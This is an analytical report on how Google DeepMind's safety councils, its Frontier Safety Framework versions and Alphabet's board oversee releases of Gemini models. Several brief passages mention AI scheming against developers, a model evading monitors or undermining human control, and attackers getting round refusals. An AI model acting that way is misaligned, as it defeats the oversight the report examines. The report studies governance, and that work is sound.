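| RSC | Task | Evaluate research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, and advise teams | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |
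| RSC | Power | Recommend whether a model proceeds, and on what conditions | Google DeepMind, October 2023 |
| RSC | Power | Inform release decisions | *Gemini 2.5*, July 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Leader | Shane Legg | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Task | Analyse AGI risk and best practices | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Power | Recommend safety measures | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |

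## What the safety framework gives the councils to decide

Google DeepMind has named the two councils in only one of the four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0. That version applied from February to September 2025 and gave the councils a possible role in approving response plans. The two versions since then require approval at more points but do not name the approver. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

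| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies named | None | AGI Safety Council, RSC and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, as examples | None | None |
| Governance section | None | Two sentences | None | One paragraph |
| Response plan after an alert | No approver | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve it | No approver | No approver |
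| Release of a model at a critical level | No approver | "Appropriate corporate governance body" must find the safety case adequate before general release | "Appropriate governance function" must find the safety case adequate before any external release | "Appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before any external release |
| Use inside Google | No approver | No approver | Governance function approves large-scale use of models at a critical level for AI research | Governance function approves high-risk use of models at a critical level for AI research or the tracked level for stealth |
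| Important change to a safety case | Not covered | No reviewer named | Governance function reviews it | Governance function reviews it |
| Review of the framework | Periodic, no reviewer named | AGI Safety Council periodically reviews implementation | Update at least yearly, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | Review at least yearly, whose results "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review |

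### How the wording changed

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that "we will formulate a response plan" without explaining who "we" were. The company was still exploring whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model crossed a warning mark, which would not have meant asking their permission. King and Legg were among the seven people who led the work on this version, so leaders of both councils helped write the rules from the start.

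Under one of the illustrative levels of protection in Version 1.0, a release had to wait until testers had shown that the safeguards met a target set in advance, with the aim of keeping incidents below a certain number. Somebody would still have had to choose the target, but a failed test would then have stopped the release without any argument about what was acceptable. Google DeepMind based its later release rule on this level of protection but dropped the target, which left more to the approver's judgement.

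Less than nine months later, Google DeepMind added a two-sentence governance section to the framework. When a Google model reached an alert threshold, the response plan would need approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council, which belongs to Google, not Google DeepMind. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

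Version 2.0 allowed either council to approve response plans but did not require approval from either. It named them only as examples of "appropriate" bodies, using "such as", and its "and/or" allowed one body to approve a plan alone. Google's Trust & Compliance Council could therefore have approved a plan without either of Google DeepMind's councils seeing it. The company did not explain who chose the body. Approving plans could still have been a serious power, because a plan could put a model's release or further development on hold until the company had adequate safeguards, and a council could presumably have refused to approve a plan that lacked a pause. The only duty version 2.0 definitely gave either council was the AGI Safety Council's periodic review, which had no fixed interval.

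Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described a separate rule for releases. A model at a critical capability level could go to general release only after an unnamed governance body had reviewed and approved its safety case. "General" meant public releases without significant restrictions on users or uses, so the company could have supplied such a model to selected customers, or used it throughout Google, without this approval.

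In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the framework's governance section, including the approval of response plans. It also made the release rule stricter, extending it to every release outside Google and to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that such internal use could itself pose a risk. It did not mention that the councils' names had been removed, although King, as co-chair of the RSC, would presumably have known whether its role had changed.

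Google DeepMind also dropped the explicit provision for a pause. In version 1.0, the company wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment, or add further protocols, if safeguards weren't ready. In version 2.0, it wrote that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no equivalent sentence. Releases still have to wait for approval, which implies a pause. No such pause is implied for further training, because under version 3.1 a model that reaches a critical level can stay in development as long as the company considers its weights secure enough.

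Version 3.1 brought back a governance section, in which Google DeepMind says it has a "well-established" structure of legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. It also says that responsibilities are "clearly defined", but the section doesn't include the definitions. Rijo counts this section among the version's editorial changes, which seems fair.

Later versions of the framework are stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a condition it has since dropped. But while version 3.0 committed the company to updating the framework every year, version 3.1 commits it only to a yearly review.

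### What needs approval under version 3.1

A footnote in version 3.1 lets staff skip the usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. That risk must be acceptable even if the model has reached a tracked or critical level. This is sensible because the approver has to assume the worst about a model that staff haven't fully assessed.

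The approver may have little information, however. The only document the footnote mentions is a safety case for a model that has reached a critical level, and it may be hard to know whether a model has reached one without the assessment. Staff could perhaps write a safety case on the assumption that it has. Google DeepMind does not explain who classifies a release as low-risk or how many testers count as a small number. The footnote loosens the rule slightly, since version 3.0 had no such exception, but version 2.0 required no approval for a release to trusted testers.

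For an ordinary external release of a model at a tracked or critical level, the governance function receives the residual risk assessment, with a safety case if the level is critical. It must decide whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, whereas in version 3.0 it decided whether the safety case was adequate. If the safety case for the hypothetical cyberattack model showed convincingly that the safeguards stop 19 attackers out of 20, a reviewer could judge the case adequate and still consider the risk from the remaining attacker unacceptable.

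The change may make little practical difference, since an adequate case in version 3.0 also had to show an acceptable level of harm. But accepting a risk on a company's behalf sounds more like a senior manager's job than a reviewer's. Google DeepMind does not say whether the approver sees the full test results or only a staff summary, or whether the approver can order more tests. It also does not mention any duty to record the reasons for a decision.

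Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a safety case played any part in a release. Barrett and colleagues examined one in which Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme, which roughly means working secretly against their developers. The company cited the argument in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had informed the decision to release the model or was only research. According to the card, an experimental version from March 2025 had not reached an alert threshold, so version 2.0 of the safety framework would not have required anyone to approve a safety case for it.

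High-risk internal use means Google employees using a model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. Version 3.0 had covered large-scale internal use. The new wording is more likely to cover a small but dangerous experiment, but it could miss a use that is risky only because thousands of employees rely on it. The approver receives an assessment of how the model might behave inside the company, including any tendency to act against its instructions and the chance that it could get round its safeguards. The approver then applies the same test of acceptable harm.

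Approval in advance is difficult to apply to one of the critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Staff must therefore have used the model heavily before it reaches the level, so the governance function could approve only what they do next. Version 2.0 had covered a model that "can or has been used" in this way, so the level could have applied earlier. An alert threshold might still give some warning, but the response plan that follows an alert no longer needs approval. It is also unclear who decides that an internal use is high-risk. If the research team makes the first judgement, it has a reason to prefer the lower category, which avoids a review.

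After a release, Google DeepMind monitors how people use the model and may learn that its safety case was wrong, for instance because criminals have found a reliable way round the cyberattack model's refusals. Staff must then submit any "material" update of the safety case to the governance function. Google DeepMind does not state what test the function applies. The review "might result in updates" to the safety case or the risk assessment, but the company does not mention withdrawing the model or set a deadline. The model presumably stays on the market in the meantime. Whoever maintains the safety case probably also decides which changes are material, in which case the governance function would see only the changes that person thought important.

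The company must review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by about April 2027. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has become seriously inadequate. Staff use research, test results, information from other companies and the record of compliance to assess whether the framework is suitable for managing the risks and whether the company has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment and any new version of the framework.

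This review of new versions is the closest surviving equivalent of the AGI Safety Council's old duty to review implementation. The council could be one of the reviewing bodies, but so could a committee of Google lawyers or Alphabet directors. Google DeepMind mentions only "review", not approval, so it is unclear whether these bodies could reject a new version.

### Decisions without an approver

Version 3.1 has no approval step for several important judgements. The most common is probably that a model has not reached any tracked or critical level. Another is that a later version of a model has not improved enough to need a full assessment, and staff may use quick, automated versions of the dangerous-capability tests to make this judgement. The people who run the tests therefore largely decide which models go to the governance function.

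The company can also accept weaker security than it recommends, or decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks, without a separate approver's agreement. Publishing the weights can't be undone, since anyone may have copied them. But it counts as an external release, so the governance function would still have to accept the remaining risk of misuse.

Google DeepMind also "aims" to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company does not say who would make that decision. It uses "we" in all these passages, much as it did in version 1.0, though it may well have internal rules that specify who decides.

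### The GovAI author's criticism

The most detailed published criticism of these gaps is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity. Google DeepMind thanked GovAI for its input on version 2.0 of the framework.

The post is favourable to version 3.1 overall. It argues that tracked levels should help the company deal with risks before they become severe, and that the new security standard gives more weight to insider threats. It also counts the clearer description of the risk process as an improvement. Its objection on governance is that outsiders cannot tell who decides or how the company settles disagreements between teams.

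The AGI Safety Council might think that a model could evade its monitors, while the people preparing the launch think that a small release makes the danger tolerable. Both sides could cite considerations that version 3.1 allows. If the more senior person decides, the outcome may depend on how much that person wants the launch.

Two of the author's other complaints make the approver's identity more important. The tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ mainly in whether the likely harm is "significant" or "severe". Google DeepMind does not explain how to tell these apart, though the distinction determines whether a model needs a safety case. The tracked level for stealth is also vague, because a model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. An approver who worries a lot about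 AI could apply that description to far more models than one who worries less.

The author also wants firmer promises about outside review. Google DeepMind involves external experts "as needed", whereas Anthropic has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

Google does not appear to have replied publicly. Google DeepMind could name specific bodies in the framework again without restricting itself much. Version 2.0 named three, and the words "such as" left it free to use others. Google could reasonably argue that a general phrase lasts longer than a committee's name, and its reorganisation four months after version 3.1 would support that. It could also argue that a public framework is not the same as its internal procedures.

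### The Launch Review forum

Google has named one body that approves model releases, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. According to Google's February 2026 report, applications built on the models go through other channels, including central reviews by risk experts and several forums of their own. Different people may therefore need to approve a new Gemini model and a new Gemini app feature.

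Google has not said publicly who sits on the forum, who chairs it, when it began or what standard it applies. Its reports from the previous year suggest that either the system or the terms Google used for it had changed. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) described "leadership reviews", in which executives with expertise in responsible AI weighed test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision". The same executives oversaw the company's frameworks and policies. In April 2025, Google described the same system to the OECD and gave the RSC as its example.

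The two documents suggest that the RSC either carried out the leadership review for Google DeepMind's models or was part of it. The forum may have taken over that review by February 2026. Or it may have existed all along as the meeting where launches got final approval, with the RSC advising it. It may also consist largely of RSC members, meeting for a narrower purpose.

Even if the forum has the final word on releases, the councils can influence a model before it gets there. The RSC can give early feedback, and the AGI Safety Council can warn about a risk that ordinary product tests would miss. Some of the decisions in version 3.1 also have little to do with launches, such as whether researchers may use an unreleased model to automate their own work, or whether the framework itself is still suitable. The councils would be more natural candidates for those decisions than a forum that reviews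 releases, although no published document assigns the decisions to them.

### Do the councils still decide?

The missing names could mean that the councils still make the decisions under a more general title, or that they now mainly advise the people who do.

The case for continuity rests largely on wording. Google DeepMind used "corporate governance bodies" in version 2.0 as a general term that included both councils. Two months later, Google called the RSC "Google DeepMind's governance body", and *Gemini 2.5* described it in similar terms that July. A reader who knew those documents would naturally have taken "governance function" in version 3.0, published in September, to mean the RSC. The company announced no transfer of power, and in April 2026 it called its governance structure "well-established", which would hardly describe a new arrangement.

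Google DeepMind has also described the RSC as a decision-maker at least once. *Imagen 3* (2024), its paper on an image generator, says the council reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". This is the strongest known statement of the RSC's power, but it is a little ambiguous, because a council can review results so that somebody else can make the decision.

The first evidence for a mainly advisory role is Google's statement that the forum approves model releases, which is the most important approval in version 3.1. The company's descriptions of the RSC had also become more modest before the forum appeared in Google's report. In April 2025 the company wrote that the council's decisions "inform releases", and by July it wrote that the council itself "informs release decisions". But the trend is not steady, since the company wrote in 2023 that the RSC made recommendations,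 which is weaker than the 2024 wording. Different employees probably wrote these sentences for different purposes, and some of the variation may mean nothing.

Another possible clue, according to the GovAI analysis, is that version 3.1 refers to Google where earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind. This might mean that the approver now sits higher in the company, but the evidence is weak because the text of version 3.0 already used "Google" almost throughout.

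The forum probably gives the final approval for releases, with the RSC as an influential adviser. This would explain why Google singled out the forum in 2026, and is consistent with most of what the company has written about the RSC. It would also explain the word "appropriate", since different bodies could then handle releases, internal use and changes to the framework. The evidence about internal use is too thin to favour either explanation.

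The AGI Safety Council's role is harder to judge. Weidinger and colleagues named it in 2024 as one of the internal groups that guided the company's safety evaluations, but no known document since version 2.0 of the framework assigns it a specific decision. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues described its work as analysis and recommendations, even though version 2.0 still listed it among the bodies that could approve response plans. The company's description of the council as an adviser therefore does not prove that it has no approval power now.

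## How the councils connect to Google's management and Alphabet's board

Google and Alphabet have published a fair amount about the upper levels of the chain of command over the councils, but almost nothing about the levels directly above them. Google DeepMind has not said to whom either council reports, so outsiders must infer this from the leaders' job titles.

The table shows the chain as of early December 2026. "Documented" means Google or Alphabet has stated the link, "inferred" means the link follows from job titles, and "unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

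| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lila Ibrahim (RSC) to Koray Kavukcuoglu | Inferred | She is Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and he runs the unit |
| Shane Legg (AGI Safety Council) to Kavukcuoglu | Inferred | Legg is the unit's chief AGI scientist |
| Helen King (RSC) to Kavukcuoglu | Unknown | She may have moved to another part of Google |
| Kavukcuoglu to Sundar Pichai | Documented | Pichai's message to staff, August 2026 |
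| Either council to Google's Trust & Compliance Council | Unknown | Version 2.0 of the safety framework named all three without ranking them |
| Either council to the AGI Futures Council | Unknown | No published connection |
| AGI Futures Council to Google's managers and Alphabet's board | Documented, advice only | Google's February 2026 report |
| Pichai to Alphabet's board | Documented | The board oversees him as Alphabet's chief executive |
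| Either council to a committee of Alphabet's board | Unknown | No published connection |

### The change of leadership in August 2026

Until August 2026 the councils' leaders presumably answered to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who answered to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over from Hassabis that month. Nolan (2026) points out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president and did not take the title of chief executive, which makes Google DeepMind look more like an ordinary division of Google.

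The new title probably changes little about formal authority, since Hassabis had no known right to refuse an instruction from Pichai. But he co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, so he could probably have resisted Pichai at less risk to himself than a newly promoted manager could. If a council had persuaded Hassabis to delay a model, it would have had a powerful ally.

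When Pichai told staff which areas Kavukcuoglu oversees, he did not mention safety, responsibility or the operations that Ibrahim runs. These presumably come under Kavukcuoglu too, because he leads the whole unit. This is most likely for Ibrahim's operations, since a chief operating officer normally reports to whoever runs the organisation.

Legg's position is less certain, because AGI is now the main subject of Hassabis's job. In their messages, Pichai and Hassabis said Hassabis would help shape the future of AGI and work with Pichai on strategy. If Google wanted the AGI Safety Council to report to someone who wasn't responsible for shipping products, Hassabis would be the obvious choice. But both men described him as an adviser to Google DeepMind's leaders, and neither said he would manage a team there. Hassabis also plans to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery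 company. Legg is therefore more likely to report to Kavukcuoglu.

Legg could still take a worry about a dangerous model to Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, and Hassabis could raise it with Pichai. This might work well, but it depends on personal relationships, and nobody is known to have a duty to pass the warning on.

It is also unclear what Hassabis chairs. A chair normally leads a board of directors, but Google DeepMind has no known board, and neither message mentioned one. He was not among Alphabet's ten directors in April 2026, and the August messages did not suggest that he would join them. He may have a lot of influence over a disputed release, but he is not known to have a vote on it.

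King's reporting line depends on whether she moved with the responsibility team that Google planned to transfer to its global affairs organisation in September. If she did, she would presumably report to Kent Walker, who heads global affairs and is also Alphabet's chief legal officer. The RSC's two chairs would then have different bosses, and Pichai would be the first manager above both. This might protect the council a little, because Kavukcuoglu could no longer decide both chairs' pay and promotion, but it might also weaken the council if Google DeepMind's staff came to see King as an outsider.

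Kavukcuoglu supervises the people who build Gemini and probably most of the people who review it. Hassabis had much the same conflict of interest. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu told staff that his primary focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap and that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity". He also wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He knows how internal review works, since he was the lead author of DeepMind's 2022 account of the AlphaFold review.

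### The Trust & Compliance Council

Google's Trust & Compliance Council is the least documented of these bodies. Google DeepMind named it in version 2.0 of the safety framework, but Google does not appear to have published its members, chair or remit. Its name suggests a company-wide committee of managers who deal with legal compliance and users' trust.

The framework listed the RSC, the AGI Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council as alternatives. It did not rank the Trust & Compliance Council above the other two, even though that council belonged to the parent company. If the RSC had rejected a plan, the text did not prohibit the team from taking it to the Trust & Compliance Council instead, though Google may have had an internal rule against this.

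The Trust & Compliance Council may well still exist, since Google DeepMind was still describing the RSC's work three months after it removed all three councils' names from the framework.

### The AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council is the only known body in which Google's senior managers and Alphabet's directors discuss AGI together. According to Google's February 2026 report, it advises both management and the board. Its topics are spreading the benefits of AGI, technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards.

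Google has not named the members. The directors among them are not necessarily independent of management, because Alphabet's board includes Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. A council whose only directors were Pichai and Brin would fit Google's description.

This council is purely advisory, but it might still matter in a dispute. A director who heard about a dangerous model there could raise the problem at a board meeting, where directors have authority over management. However, safety and security are only one of the council's four topics, and its long-term focus may leave little time to discuss a model due out next month.

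Google has not described any connection between the AGI Futures Council and the AGI Safety Council, despite their similar names. There is no public evidence that Legg briefs the Futures Council, though he would be a natural person to do so. Google also has not said whether Hassabis is a member of the Futures Council, although its subject overlaps heavily with his new job.

### Which bodies Google names from year to year

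Google names a different set of bodies almost every time it describes its AI governance. *End-to-end responsibility*, its May 2024 responsibility report, describes teams and names no councils. In April 2024, Google had moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. It had also recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust & Safety group. The company said the moves would make accountability clearer at every level.

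Google's February 2025 responsibility report did not name any bodies in its governance chapter, although version 2.0 of the safety framework, from the same month, named three.

Two months later, in its report to the OECD, Google (2025) named only the RSC. It also wrote that outside groups that test its models periodically report their results to the internal team and to "governance groups". The RSC is probably one of these governance groups. If so, it does not rely entirely on Google's staff for evidence about a model.

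By February 2026, Google's list of governance forums again omitted the RSC and included the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council instead.

These changes may not mean much. The 2024 report cites the paper by Weidinger and colleagues that names both councils, so their omission could easily have been deliberate. The reports are for a general audience and cover all of Google, whose many products have their own reviewers.

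The 2026 omission is harder to dismiss because Google was listing its governance forums, and ten months earlier it had called the RSC Google DeepMind's "governance body". King, the council's co-chair, also co-wrote the post that introduced the report. The reports do not establish why the RSC was left out. The list may cover only forums that approve launches, plus one new group that Google wanted to publicise, or the RSC may have become less important.

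### Alphabet's board

Pichai reports to Alphabet's board, which can overrule or replace him. The best account of the board's work is Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders in April before their June vote. The board has ten members and met eight times in 2025. Alphabet counts seven members as independent under Nasdaq stock exchange rules. The other three are Page, Brin and Pichai.

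Alphabet's whole board oversees AI. The company says the board is "ultimately responsible" for risk oversight, including the strategic, execution and human rights risks of AI, and that directors discuss AI strategy regularly and at length. The board's committees help with particular risks. For instance, the audit committee covers finance and infrastructure, and the compensation committee covers leadership, including AI talent.

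Information reaches the directors mainly through management. Managers assess risks across the company every year, and Alphabet says that senior managers make its AI reviews part of the company's general risk management. A warning from the RSC could reach the board this way, but several managers would probably summarise it before a director saw it. They might have good reasons to shorten it, since a company of Alphabet's size has thousands of risks to report.

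The independent directors also hold a session without Pichai at each regular board meeting. They can hire outside advisers without management's consent, for example to get their own expert opinion on whether a new Gemini model is safe. Alphabet has not said whether they have ever sought such an opinion.

The Audit and Compliance Committee had a clearer part in overseeing AI before October 2025. In its proxy statement, Alphabet (2024) said that regular reports from senior management and the committee kept the board deeply involved in the subject. Alphabet has since divided the committee's work between two committees.

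### The 2025 settlement and the new risk committee

The division reportedly came out of a lawsuit by shareholders, who had sued Alphabet's leaders on the company's behalf over antitrust violations. According to press reports, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement. It did create the committee, and adopted its charter on 22 October 2025. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, John Hennessy, who chairs the board, wrote that the new Risk and Compliance Committee reflected the board's commitment to robust oversight, but he did not mention the settlement.

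The charter of Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* does not mention AI. Under the charter, the committee helps the board oversee the company's principal "legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and its compliance with the law. These categories are broad enough to include AI. For example, if criminals used a Gemini model to attack a power grid, Alphabet would face lawsuits, new regulation and serious damage to its reputation.

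But another clause may exclude AI, because the committee is not responsible for any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly, and the board says that its full membership handles AI. The board has also told shareholders that the committee assists with AI-related risks "as needed". These statements are compatible if the committee deals with AI only when the board asks for help. Alphabet hasn't explained who decides when help is needed, so it might be unclear who should first receive a serious warning about a model.

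The committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can choose its own advisers at the company's expense. If it did take up such a warning, it could presumably read the RSC's files on a model and question Legg about his council's advice.

Managers with authority over risk and compliance may also contact the committee personally at any time. The charter does not list their job titles, so Ibrahim, King and Legg could each argue that they qualify because they lead bodies that review risks. This provision is the closest thing to a documented route from the councils to the board that bypasses both Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. A senior manager would need some courage to use it, and there is no public sign that anyone from the councils has used it.

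The separate committee gives risk its own agenda and minutes, but it has the same three members as the Audit Committee. Roger Ferguson, the chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners, chairs both. The other members are Marty Chávez, a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street, and Robin Washington, the president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. The three also had thirteen Audit Committee meetings to attend in 2025.

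The new committee met once in the ten weeks between its creation and the end of 2025. Its charter requires at least four meetings a year. The proxy statement due in spring 2027 will give the number of meetings in 2026, the committee's first full year.

The Audit Committee is not an obvious place to oversee AI safety either. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, which the company revised on the same day, covers accounting, tax, internal controls and the reliability and capacity of the company's infrastructure, but does not mention AI. The committee might review whether Google has enough data centres to run Gemini, but it has no specific duty to consider what harm Gemini could help people do. It also oversees a system for confidential and anonymous employee complaints, but only about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, so a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the company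 had ignored its safety framework would have to use another channel.

### Shareholders' attempts to change this

In June 2026 the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, a Canadian group acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and several co-filers, asked Alphabet's shareholders to vote for a proposal to make responsibility for AI clearer. The proposal would have changed the Audit Committee's charter to include formal oversight of how Alphabet develops and uses AI, and of the risks AI poses to the human rights of users and others.

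The sponsors objected to the October 2025 changes. They wrote that Alphabet had given its board committee formal oversight of civil and human rights in 2020 and had now removed it from the charters, just as the company was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. They noted that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had each assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee. They also cited the shareholder settlement as a warning about the cost of poor governance, though that case concerned antitrust and has fairly little bearing on AI.

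The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the full board oversees human rights risks from AI and that broadly worded charters let the committees adapt as new risks appear. It did not deny that the charters had changed. It also emphasised its members' technical knowledge, and cited the AI Principles, the annual responsibility reports and model cards as evidence that the company was already open about AI. It did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework or either council.

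The argument from expertise is reasonable. Hennessy is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and Page and Brin built Google's first search engine. None of them sits on the risk or audit committee, so moving AI oversight to either one might give it to directors with less expertise. But a job shared by all ten directors may get less attention than one assigned to three. The two committees must meet at least four times a year and keep minutes, whereas Alphabet has published no minimum for how often the full board discusses AI safety.

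Shareholders rejected the proposal by a wide margin. The table shows the results for this proposal, other AI proposals and one on voting rights, taken from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official vote count. The last column shows estimated results without Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong mostly to the founders. The estimate assumes that every Class B vote followed the board's recommendation.

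| Proposal, June 2026 | Sponsor | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | United Church of Canada pension plan | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Commission an outside assessment of AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on the oversight of data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.21% | 37.6% |
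| Report on water use and AI development | Inspire Investing | 1.50% | 4.6% |
| Give every share one vote | NorthStar Asset Management and Mercy Investment | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The proposal on board oversight lost by a wide margin even on the estimate that leaves out Class B shares, with nearly nine votes in ten against it, so the founders' votes do not explain its defeat. Some investors may have trusted the full board to oversee AI, while others may have disliked giving that job to a committee of financial overseers. The proposal on AI data did much better, almost matching the 12.31% it received in 2025.

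The oversight proposal can't have prompted Alphabet to create the risk committee, although the same analysis suggests it did. The proposal criticises the charter changes of October 2025, so its sponsors must have finished writing it after Alphabet created the committee.

An earlier proposal asked the board to report on how it oversees the risk that generative AI will be biased against religious or political views. It did even worse, with 0.46% of the vote, according to *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* from PRI, an international network of investors. None of these proposals concerned the councils or severe risks from frontier models specifically, so the votes are weak evidence of what shareholders think about either.

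### The founders' control

On 6 April 2026, Page held 27.4% of the votes in Alphabet and Brin held 25.3%. Together they had 52.7%, enough to decide any ordinary shareholder vote if they agreed. The largest outside holder that Alphabet listed, the investment company BlackRock, had 2.5%. The founders' voting power comes from Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. Ordinary Class A shares have one vote each, and Class C shares, which Alphabet uses to pay its employees, have none.

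This explains why the proposal to give each share one vote failed even though, by the estimate in the table, almost every outside vote supported it. Alphabet's board defends the present structure, saying it gives the company stability and the freedom to plan for the long term.

The founders' votes also let them control who sits on the board. All ten directors stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove a director without giving a reason. Hennessy won 85% of the vote in 2026, but his estimated support without Class B shares was about 54%. He would have lost if the founders had voted against him.

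Suppose the AGI Safety Council warned against releasing a model, Pichai wanted to release it anyway, and the warning reached the board. The seven independent directors could outvote Pichai and the founders and order a delay. Page and Brin could then replace those directors at the next annual meeting, though probably too late to affect that release. The founders could also elect directors who would support the council, even if most other investors wanted the model released. Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so one who wanted to protect a council would need the support of the other or of a large share of outside investors. Neither appears to have said publicly what he thinks of the councils.

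## What is known of the councils' decisions

The clearest public evidence of a decision by either council concerns Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the model's safety case before launch, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). There is no comparable record for the AGI Safety Council, and neither council is known to have delayed or refused a release.

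The best place to look for the councils' rulings is among models that set off an alert, because version 2.0 of the safety framework required someone to approve a response plan after each alert, even where Google didn't say who. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think crossed thresholds while that version applied. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed them later, under version 3.0, which had no such rule.

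### Four models that crossed an alert threshold

All four models crossed the threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Deep Think also crossed the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyber scores in the table count simulated break-ins, in which a model must find hidden information on a server. The hard tasks are set at the level of an experienced security professional.

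| Model | Release | Alert threshold crossed | Main results | Announced response | Council named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025, experimental version | Cyberattacks (a later version) | 6 of 12 hard cyber tasks for Gemini 2.5 models | Safeguards, more frequent testing | RSC, for releases in general |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4 of 12 hard cyber tasks; substantial help with parts of a weapons attack, by experts' estimate | Extra safeguards and monitoring, with a safety case | RSC, as reviewer of the safety case |
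| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard cyber tasks; 0 of 13 newer, more realistic ones | Continued safeguards | None in the safety report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro; no cyber score in the model card | Extra testing, continued safeguards | None in the model card |

The cyber scores are hard to compare because Google counts a task as solved if a single attempt succeeds, and the models had different numbers of attempts. Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would solve a task about 64% of the time with 50 attempts and 87% of the time with 100. This may partly explain why Google credited Deep Think with four hard tasks in August and Gemini 2.5 models with six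 in November. A council that saw only the totals could misjudge how close a model was to the critical level.

The experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March had not reached an alert threshold, but a later version had crossed the one for cyber by August. Google reported that it had deployed safeguards and was testing more often, which is presumably what the response plan contained. It does not appear to have said when the model reached the threshold or which body approved the plan.

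Outsiders may also know little at the time of a launch. Google first released the same model without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had carried out assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune later reported that Google published the card three weeks after the release and that one AI governance expert called it "meager". The RSC's job includes reviewing assurance evaluations, so the spokesperson's statement suggests that the council had evaluations to review before the launch, but it is not evidence that the council approved the release.

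### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, step by step

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind intended to test any frontier model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Google decided that Deep Think met this description and ran its full set of tests on a preliminary version. The prompt and technical set-up of that version differed slightly from those of the public one. Google judged that the differences did not matter, but outsiders cannot check this.

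The company then had to determine whether the model had crossed an alert threshold. Deep Think beat the best previous Gemini model on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark that Google used to assess weapons risk. But these benchmarks test only knowledge, and an attacker would need more than that to carry out an attack. Google therefore had eight internal and seven external experts work through selected attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much more likely a poorly resourced attacker would be to succeed with its help, and how much time the attacker would save. They concluded that the model gave substantial help with some stages, compared with searching the web.

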